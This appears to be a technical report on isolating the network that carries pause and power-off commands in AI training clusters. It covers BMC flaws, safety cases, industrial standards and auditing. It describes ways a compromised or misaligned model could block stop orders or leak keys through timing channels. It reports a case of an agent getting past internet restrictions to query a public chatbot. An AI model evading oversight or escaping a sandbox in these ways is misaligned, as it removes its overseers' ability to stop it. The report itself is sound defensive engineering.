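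The guidance, as quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, warns that antivirus and other common security tools don't work against a compromised BMC. It recommends replacing default passwords, putting BMCs on their own VLAN, limiting which machines can reach them, and inspecting their firmware for unexpected changes. It also tells administrators to secure BMCs they don't use, because someone may connect one by accident. A VLAN protects a BMC from other machines on the network, but not from the server it manages.

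CISA (2025) added a BMC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, citing evidence of active exploitation. The flaw let attackers bypass the login in MegaRAC, BMC software made by AMI. Eclypsium, which disclosed the flaw in March, reports in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for US federal agencies to fix it. The listing does not show that anyone has attacked an AI cluster this way.

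#### The 2026 scans

Moore scanned management devices on the public internet in 2026 and compared them with a sample inside corporate networks. Most were BMCs.

| Measure | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open to attack without a password, through previously known flaws | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Open to attack without a password, including the new flaws | 22.9% | 29.2% |
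| Give out data that helps attackers guess a password | 18.6% | 47.4% |

About a fifth of the public devices were decoys that imitate real equipment to attract attackers. Excluding them raises the public figure from 22.9 percent to about 29 percent, almost the same as in the internal sample. So the internal devices were no more secure in themselves than the public ones, and depended on the surrounding network for protection.

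Moore confirmed 123 findings across 31 vendors, 9 of them critical. Most require a valid login, but four chains of flaws in three vendors' software give an outsider administrator access without one. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names eight affected products or vendors, including OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell and AMI's MegaRAC. runZero is withholding technical details while the vendors work on the problems, and recommends that operators restrict access to unpatched BMCs.

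runZero sells tools for finding such devices, which gives Moore an interest in the result. Another company's count supports part of it, however. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reports that nearly 25,000 of the BMCs found by the security company Lava gave out password data before login. Moore's slides put the number at 23,288 in one place and 24,129 in another. Lava also found ransom notes on some of the interfaces, and showed that unique factory passwords from two manufacturers were predictable enough to recover.

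The scans don't count AI clusters separately, and a careful operator wouldn't put a cluster's BMCs on the internet. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws in AMI firmware that data centres commonly use, and nine working attacks that NVIDIA's researchers developed. Starting from the BMC, they gained control of the server's main system without a user's password. The work dates from about 2023 and AMI has issued fixes, but NVIDIA notes that AI systems such as its DGX H100 still depend on BMCs.

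### A port that serves both the BMC and the server

On some servers, the BMC shares a network port with the main system, although network diagrams usually show it with its own. Moore points out that the board's designer often makes this choice long before anyone plans the network. When the port is shared, the BMC's traffic passes through a switch port with filters meant for the server. If those filters give the server internet access, they may also let machines on the internet reach the BMC.

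The port a BMC uses can also change after installation. An administrator can move some BMCs to the shared port with a command, and Bonkoski and Halderman noted that their Supermicro BMC could switch ports automatically. If a technician unplugged the management cable on such a server, its BMC could appear on the network that carries model-facing traffic (inferred).

The one advantage of automatic switching is that a stop command might still get through when the management cable fails. The operator can get the same benefit more safely from a switched power unit on a separate network. BMCs should use only their dedicated ports, with automatic switching disabled. The server's switch port should refuse the BMC's hardware address, so that a wrong setting causes a visible failure instead of an unnoticed connection. Sites that share ports to save money, like those in Omnia's second layout, can't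 do this and have to rely on filters that treat the BMC and the server separately.

### Administrators' machines and the TRITON attack

An administrator who reads email and sends power commands on the same laptop has connected the control network to the internet. NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) recommends dedicated machines that connect only to the management network, with at least two so that one failure doesn't lock staff out. For the most important devices, it suggests a console switch, which gives administrators a text connection to each device without letting one compromised device reach the others.

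In 2017, intruders used an administrator's machine to reach the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system's controllers shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous, a job similar to that of an AI cluster's stop mechanism. FireEye, a security company that investigated, reported that the intruders gained remote access over the plant's network to a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. From there they installed malware now known as TRITON. The controllers had a physical key switch that could prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

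Some of the controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down. FireEye believed the intruders triggered the shutdown by accident. The controllers' built-in response protected the plant after the network separation failed.

A safety system can be separate in the plans while a single computer connects it to everything else. An AI operator would have the same problem if the machine that updates BMCs or control agents were also on the company network. Operators can also copy the key switch by requiring a physical action, where the hardware allows it, before anyone changes the software that carries out stop commands. They can then check that staff have restored the protection afterwards. Unlike those controllers, an AI node won't stop on its own unless the operator has given it a lease or a watchdog.

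### Shared login, name and time services

Two networks with separate cables often use the same login server. The NSA calls such a shared service a "hop point", because an intruder who takes it over from one network can use it to enter the other. The NSA is describing virtual networks, but a shared login server would also connect physically separate ones. The control network therefore needs its own login and logging servers, and local emergency accounts in case those servers fail.

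BMCs make this harder. According to the 2023 guidance, most of them don't work with central systems for managing user accounts. A BMC can therefore check a password during an outage without contacting another server, but when an administrator leaves, staff have to remove the account from every BMC. In a cluster of 2,048 nodes, missing 1 percent would leave about 20 BMCs that a former employee could still command. A program that changes all the passwords and then tests the old ones would catch most of these omissions.

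An intruder who controls name lookup could direct a command to the wrong machine, which is another reason to store addresses on the control servers.

Operators are more likely to overlook time. Suppose a control agent rejects any command more than 30 seconds old. If a fault or an intruder sets the node's clock a minute fast, every genuine command looks a minute old, and the agent rejects them all. If the clock is an hour slow, a command that someone recorded an hour ago looks new. A large enough error also makes valid certificates appear expired.

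The control network should have its own time servers and raise an alert when clocks differ. Agents can detect old stop orders by sequence number instead of timestamp, since sequence numbers don't depend on the clock. Leases should rely on a timer that counts elapsed seconds, so that changing the date can't extend them.

### Firmware updates

The firmware update server can replace the software on the BMCs, network cards and switches that the separation depends on. An intruder who controls it, or a supplier who ships a bad update, could disable several defences at once. Digital signatures stop others from altering an update but don't help if the supplier's own software is faulty.

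Security updates in 2026 covered several parts of the network. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists updates from 28 July for network cards and DPUs. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) covers software for Ethernet and InfiniBand switches, including a flaw that could let an attacker run code on a switch. Heise's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* had earlier reported a flaw in BlueField cards that could let someone with access to the management interface change the configuration, though there were no reports of attacks at the time. NVIDIA's claim that a compromised host can't bypass the card's rules therefore depends on keeping the card's software up to date.

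Updating too slowly and updating everything at once are both risky. The 2023 guidance suggests checking for BMC updates monthly or quarterly. A quarterly check could come more than two months after the three-week deadline for CVE-2024-54085, so an operator also needs to follow urgent warnings between checks. A faulty update sent to all 2,048 BMCs could remove the power-off path from the whole cluster. Staff can reduce this risk by updating a few nodes first, confirming that they still power off on command, and updating the power units on a different day.

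A successful update doesn't prove that a BMC is clean, because the BMC reports its own version. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware found in HPE BMCs in 2021, which faked updates and stayed in place. Reinstalling the server's operating system wouldn't remove it either, since the BMC has its own storage. For important machines, the operator needs a way to read the firmware without relying on the BMC's report. When parts are retired, US-CERT advised destroying any chip that might still hold passwords if there was no reliable way to erase it.

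### Monitoring agents

A monitoring agent collects information on the node and sends it to the control network, so it connects the two sides by design. An agent with broad permissions gives an intruder another way to control the node. If the agent can also log in to the control servers, it opens a path from the node to those servers.

DCGM Exporter, NVIDIA's software for reporting GPU measurements, received security fixes in July 2026. An operator can limit the harm from such flaws by allowing the exporter only to send data to one address. The exporter's key should identify a single node and not authorize any commands. The server that receives the data should treat every entry as untrusted text.

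To check the reports of an agent on a compromised node, the operator needs measurements from equipment that code on the node can't reach. For example, a power unit can show that a supposedly idle node is drawing as much electricity as a busy one, and a switch can count traffic that the node hasn't reported. These measurements can show that the agent's report is wrong, but they can't identify what a model is doing.

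### Timing signals and other residual routes

Some routes remain even when every filter works. Two programs that share hardware can affect each other's speed, so one can send information by alternating between heavy use of the hardware and idling while the other measures the delays. The same effect can leak information by accident.

How much this matters depends on what leaks. At an assumed rate of one bit per second, a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes to leak, while a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 250,000 years. Slowing the signal therefore protects large files far better than keys. Control keys are safest on machines that never run models, preferably in a chip that uses a key without releasing it.

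*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found such leaks in GPU caches, electromagnetic signals and the feature that divides one GPU among several users. Attacks that exploit these leaks usually require the attacker and the victim to share a GPU. A monitor on the same GPU as the model it watches would meet that condition (inferred), but one on a separate server would not.

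Gu and colleagues examine a protected mode in which NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt data travelling to and from the processor. The mode's designers assume an attacker may control the server and its BMC. They aim to keep data secret and unaltered even then, but not to keep the machine available. The encryption could stop a compromised BMC from reading a monitor's data (inferred), but the BMC could still switch off the server before the monitor sent an alert.

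## When is a separate control network worth its cost?

A separate control network is worth its cost when the model's own code could block a stop order and blocking it could lead to serious harm. This is the case for most training and testing of models that can run programs. Logical separation is often enough for models that only answer questions, and for machines that halt by themselves when control messages stop arriving. To choose between the two, an operator has to state exactly what the network should guarantee, then look for anything that would break that guarantee.

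### A safety case for the pause command

A safety case is a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, supported by an argument with evidence for each step. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). It has since spread to fields such as cars, healthcare and tall buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that AI developers use the method to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

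Suppose the claim is that no single workload failure or compromise can block a pause command. "Single compromise" and "block" need definitions. A job can run on hundreds of nodes, so a single compromise may give the job's code control of all their operating systems at once. "Block" needs a time limit, such as two minutes, because a command that arrives the next day is useless. With those definitions, the claim depends on five smaller claims.

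| Smaller claim | Argument | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The workload can't delay the order | The order has its own switches, or a priority queue with reserved memory | A training load that holds the order up for more than two minutes |
| The workload can't reach the equipment that sends or carries the order | Filters outside the node refuse its packets, and the link from its operating system to its BMC is off | One connection from a node to a control server, a BMC or a switch's management port |
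| The order needs no service that the workload can disable | Control servers store their own addresses, keys and accounts | A step that needs shared name lookup, or a Kubernetes server that jobs can flood |
| The node obeys even if its operating system doesn't | A BMC, power unit or lease outside the operating system halts it | A node that keeps running after its control agent stops |
| The operator can tell that the node has stopped | A power unit measures the node's electricity use | A confirmation that comes only from the node |

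The evidence would come from inspections and tests of the real cluster.

If a job's code disables the control agent, the operator can't pause the job and can only cut the power. The exception is a job inside a virtual machine, which the software underneath can freeze from outside. Without virtual machines, the most an operator can claim is that no single workload compromise can block every order to stop. That claim doesn't cover insiders, suppliers or faults in the control network, which need separate arguments.

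### OpenAI's isolation requirement

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had designed its network isolation so that taking over one workload, or one service that supports it, isn't enough to get unauthorised access to the internet or the company's other internal networks. Including supporting services makes the claim stronger, because a service that many jobs share is a likely bridge between networks. OpenAI also removed some potentially vulnerable shared services.

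This was a statement about design, not a test result. It also covers only access, the second row of the table. A compromised job that stayed inside its own network could still fill the links that carry a pause order.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The August claim was false for that environment if one gap was enough, and true but too weak if the agent needed two. The new controls also may not have covered that environment yet, since OpenAI was still moving workloads to them in August.

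OpenAI has since tightened its design. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training with no live internet access. Sandboxes limit what the model may do, virtual machines separate it from the computer underneath, and outer network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. To test this isolation, teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to escape or to contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. These tests are better evidence than a design statement because they could show that the isolation fails. They are less reassuring if the next model is much more capable than the models used in the tests.

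In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposes structured safety documentation for every frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI wants these written arguments before training continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

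Some of OpenAI's guidelines apply directly to networks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should attack their own sandboxes, the infrastructure under them and every service the model could touch, including caches of internet pages. They should also keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, adds that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A colleague should write a dissenting report on each safety case, and any senior reviewer can veto the run.

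The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected training if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new vulnerability. The plan works only if the pause commands work, so every such safety case should include the claim about pause commands (inferred).

### What critics say about AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that safety cases for frontier AI use the method's name but leave out much of its substance. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. Many AI safety cases instead argue that a finished model is safe because testers found no serious problem. An aircraft engine, by comparison, is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and a crash-free test flight is only part of the evidence.

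They also object to claims that cite test results without explaining why the results support the claim. In one AI case they examine, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is backed by evidence, but nothing explains why that evidence is sufficient. A network operator would make the same mistake by declaring the control network isolated because a scan from one node failed to reach any BMC. The operator would also need to explain why the result should apply to the other 2,047 nodes and still hold after the next firmware update.

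The remedy is to write the case before buying the switches and revise it whenever staff change the cabling, filters or firmware. Otherwise, it becomes what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that justifies what the operator was going to do anyway.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He argues that companies under pressure would therefore produce confusing arguments, get approval and carry on. This is a serious problem for claims about a model's intentions, but much less so for claims about a network, because an auditor can disconnect a switch and see whether the order still arrives.

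A sound case for the network could make a weak case for the model look better than it is. A working pause command doesn't show that a model is safe, or that anyone will notice in time if it isn't. The blogger thezvi similarly argues that following OpenAI's whole list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

### How other industries argue independence

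Chemical plants and refineries usually have two control systems. The ordinary one keeps temperatures and pressures where operators want them, and a separate safety system shuts equipment down if temperatures or pressures become dangerous. Among international standards, IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in process plants.

IEC 61511 requires the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system, unless the owner builds the ordinary system to the safety standard too. An AI operator faces the same choice. If stop orders and training traffic share a switch, every change to that switch needs the same review as a change to safety equipment. Training networks change often, so engineers would either be slowed down by the reviews or start doing them carelessly. A small separate network limits the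 strict rules to a few switches that seldom change, and the review work this saves offsets part of the network's cost.

IEC 61511 also normally limits the risk reduction credited to the ordinary control system to a factor of ten. By analogy, a cluster operator might count a pause through the scheduler as useful but not as the main protection.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most detailed rules for links between safety equipment and everything else. *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (DI&C-ISG-04, 2009) was interim guidance for NRC reviewers. The NRC moved it into a permanent regulatory guide in July 2023.

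Reactors have several redundant sets of safety equipment, called divisions. Under the guidance, a safety channel should not need any information or resource from outside its division to function, and nothing outside the division may stop or delay it. The protection against outside interference must be inside the division, so that it doesn't depend on outside equipment working correctly. In an AI cluster, this would put the filter at the edge of the control network, not on the GPU node (inferred).

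The NRC accepts two-way links between safety and other equipment, with restrictions. A separate processor should handle communications, so that a bad message can't interrupt the processor that protects the reactor. Vital messages, such as votes on whether to shut down, should go directly from sender to receiver over a dedicated cable, and a designer who uses another method has to justify it and match the cable's reliability. Every link needs enough capacity for all its functions, and designers should use tests to confirm how sensitive the safety system is to congestion.

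The rules for changing safety software are stricter. Staff must prevent changes during operation by unplugging the maintenance computer or using a key switch that physically breaks the circuit. A software lock isn't acceptable. A key switch helps only if staff turn it back after making changes, which they hadn't done before the TRITON attack.

In a reactor, commands that put equipment in a safe state override all others, while commands that only cancel a safe-state command have lower priority. An AI operator could copy this by making a pause override any order to resume, including an automatic restart by the scheduler. Reactor operators may use ordinary workstations for safety tasks, as long as they could do all of those tasks with safety-grade controls alone. Similarly, an AI operator's staff could routinely pause jobs through Slurm if they always had a way to pause them without it.

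The guidance is much stricter than the claim about pause commands in one respect. Reactor safety systems have to work despite any single failure, and a fault that begins in non-safety equipment doesn't count as that failure. Designers therefore have to plan for an outside fault and an internal failure at the same time (inferred). For an AI cluster, the equivalent claim would be that a compromised workload can't block a stop order even while one control server or control switch is broken, which is a good reason to buy two control switches.

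The comparison with reactors has limits. Their safety channels exchange small messages in a fixed format, while activity logs are large and contain whatever a model wrote. The NRC also notes that some valves have no position that is always safe. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's database could leave the data unusable (inferred).

### The effect of shared failures

Suppose an operator has two ways to stop a node, and each is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is:

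0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is one in a million, or about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose that 10 percent of each path's downtime comes from common-cause failures, events that disable both paths together. The common causes account for 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The remaining 90 percent of each path's downtime is independent and adds very little:

0.0001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000101

Both paths are now down together about one time in 10,000, or 53 minutes a year, which is a hundred times worse.

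| Design | Chance that every path is down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| One path | 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| Two paths, no shared failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 seconds |
| Two paths, 1% shared | About 1 in 91,000 | 6 minutes |
| Two paths, 10% shared | About 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| Three paths, 10% shared by all | About 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes |

A third path adds almost no protection if the same causes can take down all three. Reducing the share of failures that affect both paths from 10 percent to 1 percent helps about as much as making both paths ten times more reliable, and it may only require moving some cables.

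The 10 percent is an assumption. IEC 61508 includes a scoring method for estimating the shared fraction, which gives results from about 0.5 to 10 percent depending on the type of equipment and how well its designers separated it. The outages described earlier can't be used to estimate the fraction for networks, but Facebook's loss of its main and out-of-band networks together shows that it isn't always small.

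Two paths can't be more reliable together than the equipment they share. In NVIDIA's GB200 SuperPOD, a pause command sent through the scheduler and a power-off command sent through the BMC both pass through the same pair of larger switches. If that pair were unavailable 0.01 percent of the time, both methods would fail for at least 53 minutes a year, no matter how reliable the rest of each path was.

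If one failure cuts power to both the control switches and the nodes, the operator loses contact, but the model stops too. It is dangerous for the control switches to lose power while the nodes keep running on another supply. Two control switches should therefore have different power sources, and at least one should stay on as long as the nodes do.

Software is the easiest common cause of failure to miss because it doesn't appear on a wiring diagram. A program that configures both networks can break both with one mistake, and switches with the same firmware have the same bugs. Buying the control switches from another manufacturer makes shared bugs less likely, but staff then have to learn a second product. An easier precaution is to make changes to the two networks on different days, using different administrator accounts.

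#### Attacks and silent faults

The calculation assumes that outages happen at random. If they did, an operator who gave ten stop orders a year over a single path that was down 0.1 percent of the time would have only about a 1 percent chance per year of finding it down. But operators are more likely to need a stop when something is already going wrong on the cluster, and an attacker can choose when to block the path. The case for a separate network therefore rests mainly on these two risks, which the calculation leaves out.

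An operator who doesn't test the second path also loses most of its benefit, because faults can go unnoticed. If a seldom-used BMC path broke and nobody noticed for a month, it would be unavailable for about 8.3 percent of that year. The chance that it and the everyday path were both down at once would then be about one in 12,000, even if their failures had no shared causes.

### What a second network costs

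With one port per BMC, the 2,048-node cluster needs 43 switches with 48 ports each. Connecting each switch to a pair of upper switches for redundancy brings the total to 45 switches and 2,134 cables, not counting the control servers' own connections. Control agents with their own ports would need about as many switches and cables again, and so would other devices with BMCs, such as DPUs.

Many operators have already bought most of the equipment for a separate control network. In the 2,048-node example, an operator with the GB200 SuperPOD's layout could physically separate the BMC network by adding two upper switches and moving 86 cables. Physical separation looks expensive mainly when an operator has no management network to start with, and few large clusters lack one.

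The budget is small compared with the price of the GPUs. If an eight-GPU node costs $300,000, 2,048 nodes cost about $614 million. A budget of 0.1 percent of that is $614,400, or about $13,700 for each of the 45 switches, including its share of cables and installation. Ordinary 1-gigabit switches usually cost less than that.

A separate control network needs continuing labour. If each switch needs an hour of updates and checks a month, 45 switches take 540 hours a year, nearly a third of one person's working time. Repairs also become slower in some ways, because staff have two networks to examine when a node stops responding and twice as many cables to reconnect when they replace it. They also have to keep more parts in stock. A second network that nobody has time to update could be less secure than a well-maintained VLAN.

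OpenAI's experience suggests that lost research time is the larger expense. The company said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads were still paused in August while it moved them to stricter environments. Those standards cover sandboxes, permissions and testing as well as networks, so the statement isn't an estimate for a control network alone. But it suggests that adding separation to a busy cluster costs far more than designing it in, because the GPUs sit idle during the work.

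Separation can also save money. The earlier lease calculation assumed that each unnecessary stop wastes 1.5 hours of computing. On 2,048 nodes with eight GPUs each, that is 24,576 GPU-hours, or about $49,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. A control network that prevented 13 such stops over its lifetime would recover its $614,400 cost. An operator who doesn't use leases doesn't get this saving and has to justify the cost by the harm the network might prevent.

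### Does authentication make the network irrelevant?

Zero trust is a security approach in which a system checks every request, no matter where on the network it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST Special Publication 800-207, 2020) sets out its principles. An advocate of zero trust could argue that the operator should spend money on better authentication instead of a separate control network, because a forged command fails on any network if every BMC and control agent verifies a signature on every command.

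The objection is right about forgery. An operator who relies on a separate cable instead of authentication is worse off than one who signs commands on a shared network. Isambard-AI, for example, protects commands with token checks.

But authentication doesn't guarantee delivery. A signed message can still be delayed or lost because of a full queue, a failed switch or a deleted route. An intruder may want to keep a job running, in which case blocking a genuine pause order is more useful than forging one. NIST's publication lists denial of service among the threats to zero-trust systems. It also calls for the components that make and enforce access decisions to communicate over a network that is logically separate from ordinary traffic. Zero trust therefore supports some separation of control traffic, though not necessarily separate cables.

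A better version of the objection combines authentication with leases. If a node halts when it doesn't receive a signed renewal, a hostile job that filled the network to block control messages would shut itself down. As long as the job can't control the lease mechanism, this greatly weakens the security argument for separate cables. However, any congestion or switch failure can also stop healthy jobs. With strict leases, a separate network mostly prevents unnecessary stops, and the operator can compare its price with the computing time it saves.

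### When logical separation is enough

Logical separation is a reasonable choice if losing the shared equipment would also stop the model, or would leave it unable to do much harm. The second condition is more likely to hold for a model that only answers questions and has no tools, because an operator can refuse requests at the routing servers. It may also hold for a small cluster with staff in the building who can cut the power within minutes.

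Activity logs usually don't need their own cables either. If each entry has a signature and a sequence number, and the node can store entries until the link recovers, a delay does little harm. The exception is when a tool call must wait for its log entry.

Even then, the operator needs priority queues with reserved memory, filters that refuse traffic by default, and switch settings that nodes can't change.

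Physical separation is the better choice for clusters that several customers share and for training or testing models that can run code, especially models with strong hacking skills. In either case, code running on the cluster might find and exploit an error in a filter. Such a cluster needs at least a dedicated BMC port on every node and separate switches all the way to the control servers. The operator can still send pause orders to the control agents over the in-band network if it accepts that the orders may fail and has a tested way to cut the power instead.

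## How can an auditor check that the separation is real?

An auditor needs more than a diagram or a single test to confirm that a control network is separate. Configuration files show what the switches should do, and probes show what gets through on the day of the test. Only a drill shows whether a stop order still arrives when the main network is down. The auditor also needs a written requirement to test against, but the closest published standards are better suited to preventing leaks of secret information than to ensuring that orders arrive.

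### What to audit against

The usual starting point in the United States is NIST's catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Each control is a requirement with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Six of the controls fit a control network. The last column of the table is a suggested use in an AI cluster, not NIST's wording.

| Control | What it requires | Suggested use |
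|---|---|---|
| SC-7(13) | Physically separate subnetworks for chosen security tools | Monitors and log servers |
| SC-7(15) | A dedicated, managed interface for administrators' network access | Consoles that send pause and power commands |
| SC-7(21) | Isolation of the components that support chosen functions | Control servers and BMCs |
| SC-7(29) | Physically or logically separate subnetworks for critical functions | The whole path of a stop order |
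| SC-32 | Division of the system into separate physical or logical domains | Control servers in their own racks or room |
| SC-37 | Out-of-band channels for chosen information | Stop orders |

NIST's SC-7(29) is the best fit. Its example is an airliner with separate physical subnetworks for command and control and for in-flight entertainment, which gives more assurance that the critical functions can be trusted. SC-7(13) is stricter because it allows only physical separation, but it has the narrower purpose of stopping intruders from discovering how defenders analyse attacks.

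Of the six, only SC-37 is specifically about out-of-band channels. These include local access to a machine and physically separate network paths, according to the *SC-37* page of csf.tools' online guide to the catalogue. The out-of-band network in NVIDIA's GB200 SuperPOD might not qualify, because its upper switches also carry in-band traffic (inferred).

The auditor should first read how the operator filled in the blanks in SC-7(29). Two operators can both claim to meet it even if one uses separate switches and the other uses a VLAN. An operator could also list its log servers as critical and leave out its BMCs. None of the six requirements sets a time limit for delivering a message, so the auditor has to take the limit from the operator's safety case.

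Another control in the catalogue, SC-7(18), requires that a failed firewall or router not leave the system in an insecure state. To protect model weights, the failed device normally has to block all traffic, including an order to stop the nodes. The auditor should switch the device off during a test and check that the operator has another way to stop the nodes.

#### Zones for supercomputers and AI data centres

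NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) describes a supercomputer as having four zones, for computing, data storage, outside access and management. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, adapts these zones to AI. In the draft, the access zone also handles tasks such as routing and logging requests to models, and out-of-band networks connect the BMCs to the management zone.

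The zones are too broad to show whether a stop command would get through. The management zone in the original design holds the job scheduler, name lookup, monitoring and identity management. A cluster could keep all four zones apart and still lose its stop commands if name lookup failed. The AI draft also leaves the building's power and cooling systems to a separate project, so an audit based on it might miss the switched power units that serve as the backup when a BMC fails (inferred).

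In May, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version of SP 800-234, NIST's security overlay for high-performance computing. An overlay modifies an existing list of controls. This one starts from NIST's moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls to supercomputers.

Standards for AI data centres are at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson write that these centres lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices. The comment period on their draft closed on 25 September 2026. For a workshop that July, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on three proposals: SL5, a RAND standard called SL3, and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST centre where Tomlinson works. The US agencies' October practices for AI incidents are voluntary, so they don't require an operator to let an auditor in.

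#### The SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay on SP 800-53 for AI developers who expect attacks by the most capable states. Version 0.1, from March 2026, places every system with direct access to protected model weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network inside a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

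The limit also restricts monitoring. The draft leaves the exact rate open, but if an operator wanted one terabyte of weights to take a year to leave, the limit would be about 254 kilobits per second. The activity logs in the earlier 2,048-node example need 1.6 gigabits per second, about 6,500 times as much, so they would have to stay in the enclave or leave on encrypted disks. Alerts could get out, at up to about 30 a second if each is 1,000 bytes. But the model's permitted outputs would use the same link and could delay them (inferred), so an auditor should check that alerts have a reserved share.

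The draft treats misaligned models, which may try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a kind of insider threat. It says defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such models, but it includes no measures specific to misaligned AI. The defences do overlap for theft, but they overlap less for stop orders, because a spy who wants the weights has little reason to keep a job running.

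The section on network and communications controls uses SC-7(21) and SC-32 to define the enclaves but doesn't include SC-7(13), SC-7(15) or SC-37. The task force didn't necessarily reject these three, because the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and leaves most other controls to existing high-security baselines. Later versions will map the controls of Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department security level, to SL5. Two pages of an unofficial reference site, myctrl.tools' *SC-7(13) Boundary Protection* and *SC-7(15) Boundary Protection*, list those two controls at Impact Level 6. SC-37 could more easily be left out, because csf.tools shows it in none of NIST's low, moderate and high baselines.

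Leaving an administrators' interface until later is reasonable, since an operator can add one to a finished building. Physically separate subnetworks are harder to postpone because they need space for cables and switches, which is cheapest to plan before construction.

The draft also requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every link between buildings. If each device were down 0.1 percent of the time and either failure blocked the link, the link would be down for about 17.5 hours a year. The task force lists redundancy for these devices as an open question. Until the task force resolves it, each building needs its own way to stop the machines inside it.

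#### The management plane as a top-tier network

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards with the design of clusters that train frontier models. It finds that these standards work well in the settings they were designed for, which don't include AI training. For example, they rely on inspecting traffic at fixed points, which the fabrics between accelerators don't have.

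The analysis recommends treating the management plane as a Tier-0 network because an attack on BMCs, schedulers, firmware tools or fabric managers can spread across a whole cluster. Tier-0 systems control everything else and so need the strictest protection. That means isolating management networks, hardening the routes to BMCs, monitoring them where possible and vetting firmware suppliers. The analysis also recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline, which is better than SP 800-234's moderate one for a cluster whose models could do serious harm.

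The missing inspection points matter less to an auditor of the control network than to someone looking for stolen weights. The auditor only has to establish that traffic inside the training fabric can't reach the control network, which doesn't require understanding that traffic. The tests should therefore concentrate on the boundary between the two.

### Counting cables and ports

To take an inventory, the auditor compares a list of every cable and port that should exist with a list of those found. The auditor can query the switches to see which ports are active and which hardware addresses have sent them packets. The auditor can then match those addresses to machines and look for any machine that appears on both the control network and another network without permission.

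Electronic lists miss cables that nobody has used recently and devices that pass traffic through without sending identifying messages, so someone also has to inspect the racks in person. This is easier if each side of the boundary has clearly identified and physically separate cable trays and patch panels, as suggested in NIST's SC-7(14).

A single forgotten cable is enough to break the separation, so checking a sample is a poor substitute for checking every cable. The separate BMC network in the earlier cost example has 2,134 cables. If one of them led to the wrong network, a random sample of 100 would have a 4.7 percent chance of including it. If 21 were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 64 percent of the time. A sample is good for estimating how carefully staff keep their records.

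### Calculating what can reach what

The five header fields that an ordinary filter checks add up to 104 bits. That allows about 2 × 10³¹ different headers, far too many to send as test packets. Software can instead calculate what happens to all of them by processing them in sets.

Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown introduced a general method for this in 2012, which they called Header Space Analysis. In outline, an auditor would use it as follows:

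1. Start with the set of all possible headers at a port on the workload network.
2. For each switch, router or filter on the way, remove the headers it would drop, change the ones it would rewrite, and pass the rest to the ports it would send them to.
3. Repeat until the sets reach the edges of the network.
4. Look at the set that arrives at the BMCs. If it is empty, no packet can get there through the equipment in the model. If it isn't, every header in it is an example of a packet that gets through.

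Suppose a mistaken rule lets workloads reach 10.10.8.0/21, half of the BMC block in the address plan. The software represents all 2,048 addresses as a single pattern in which the last 11 bits can have any value, so it doesn't have to try them one at a time.

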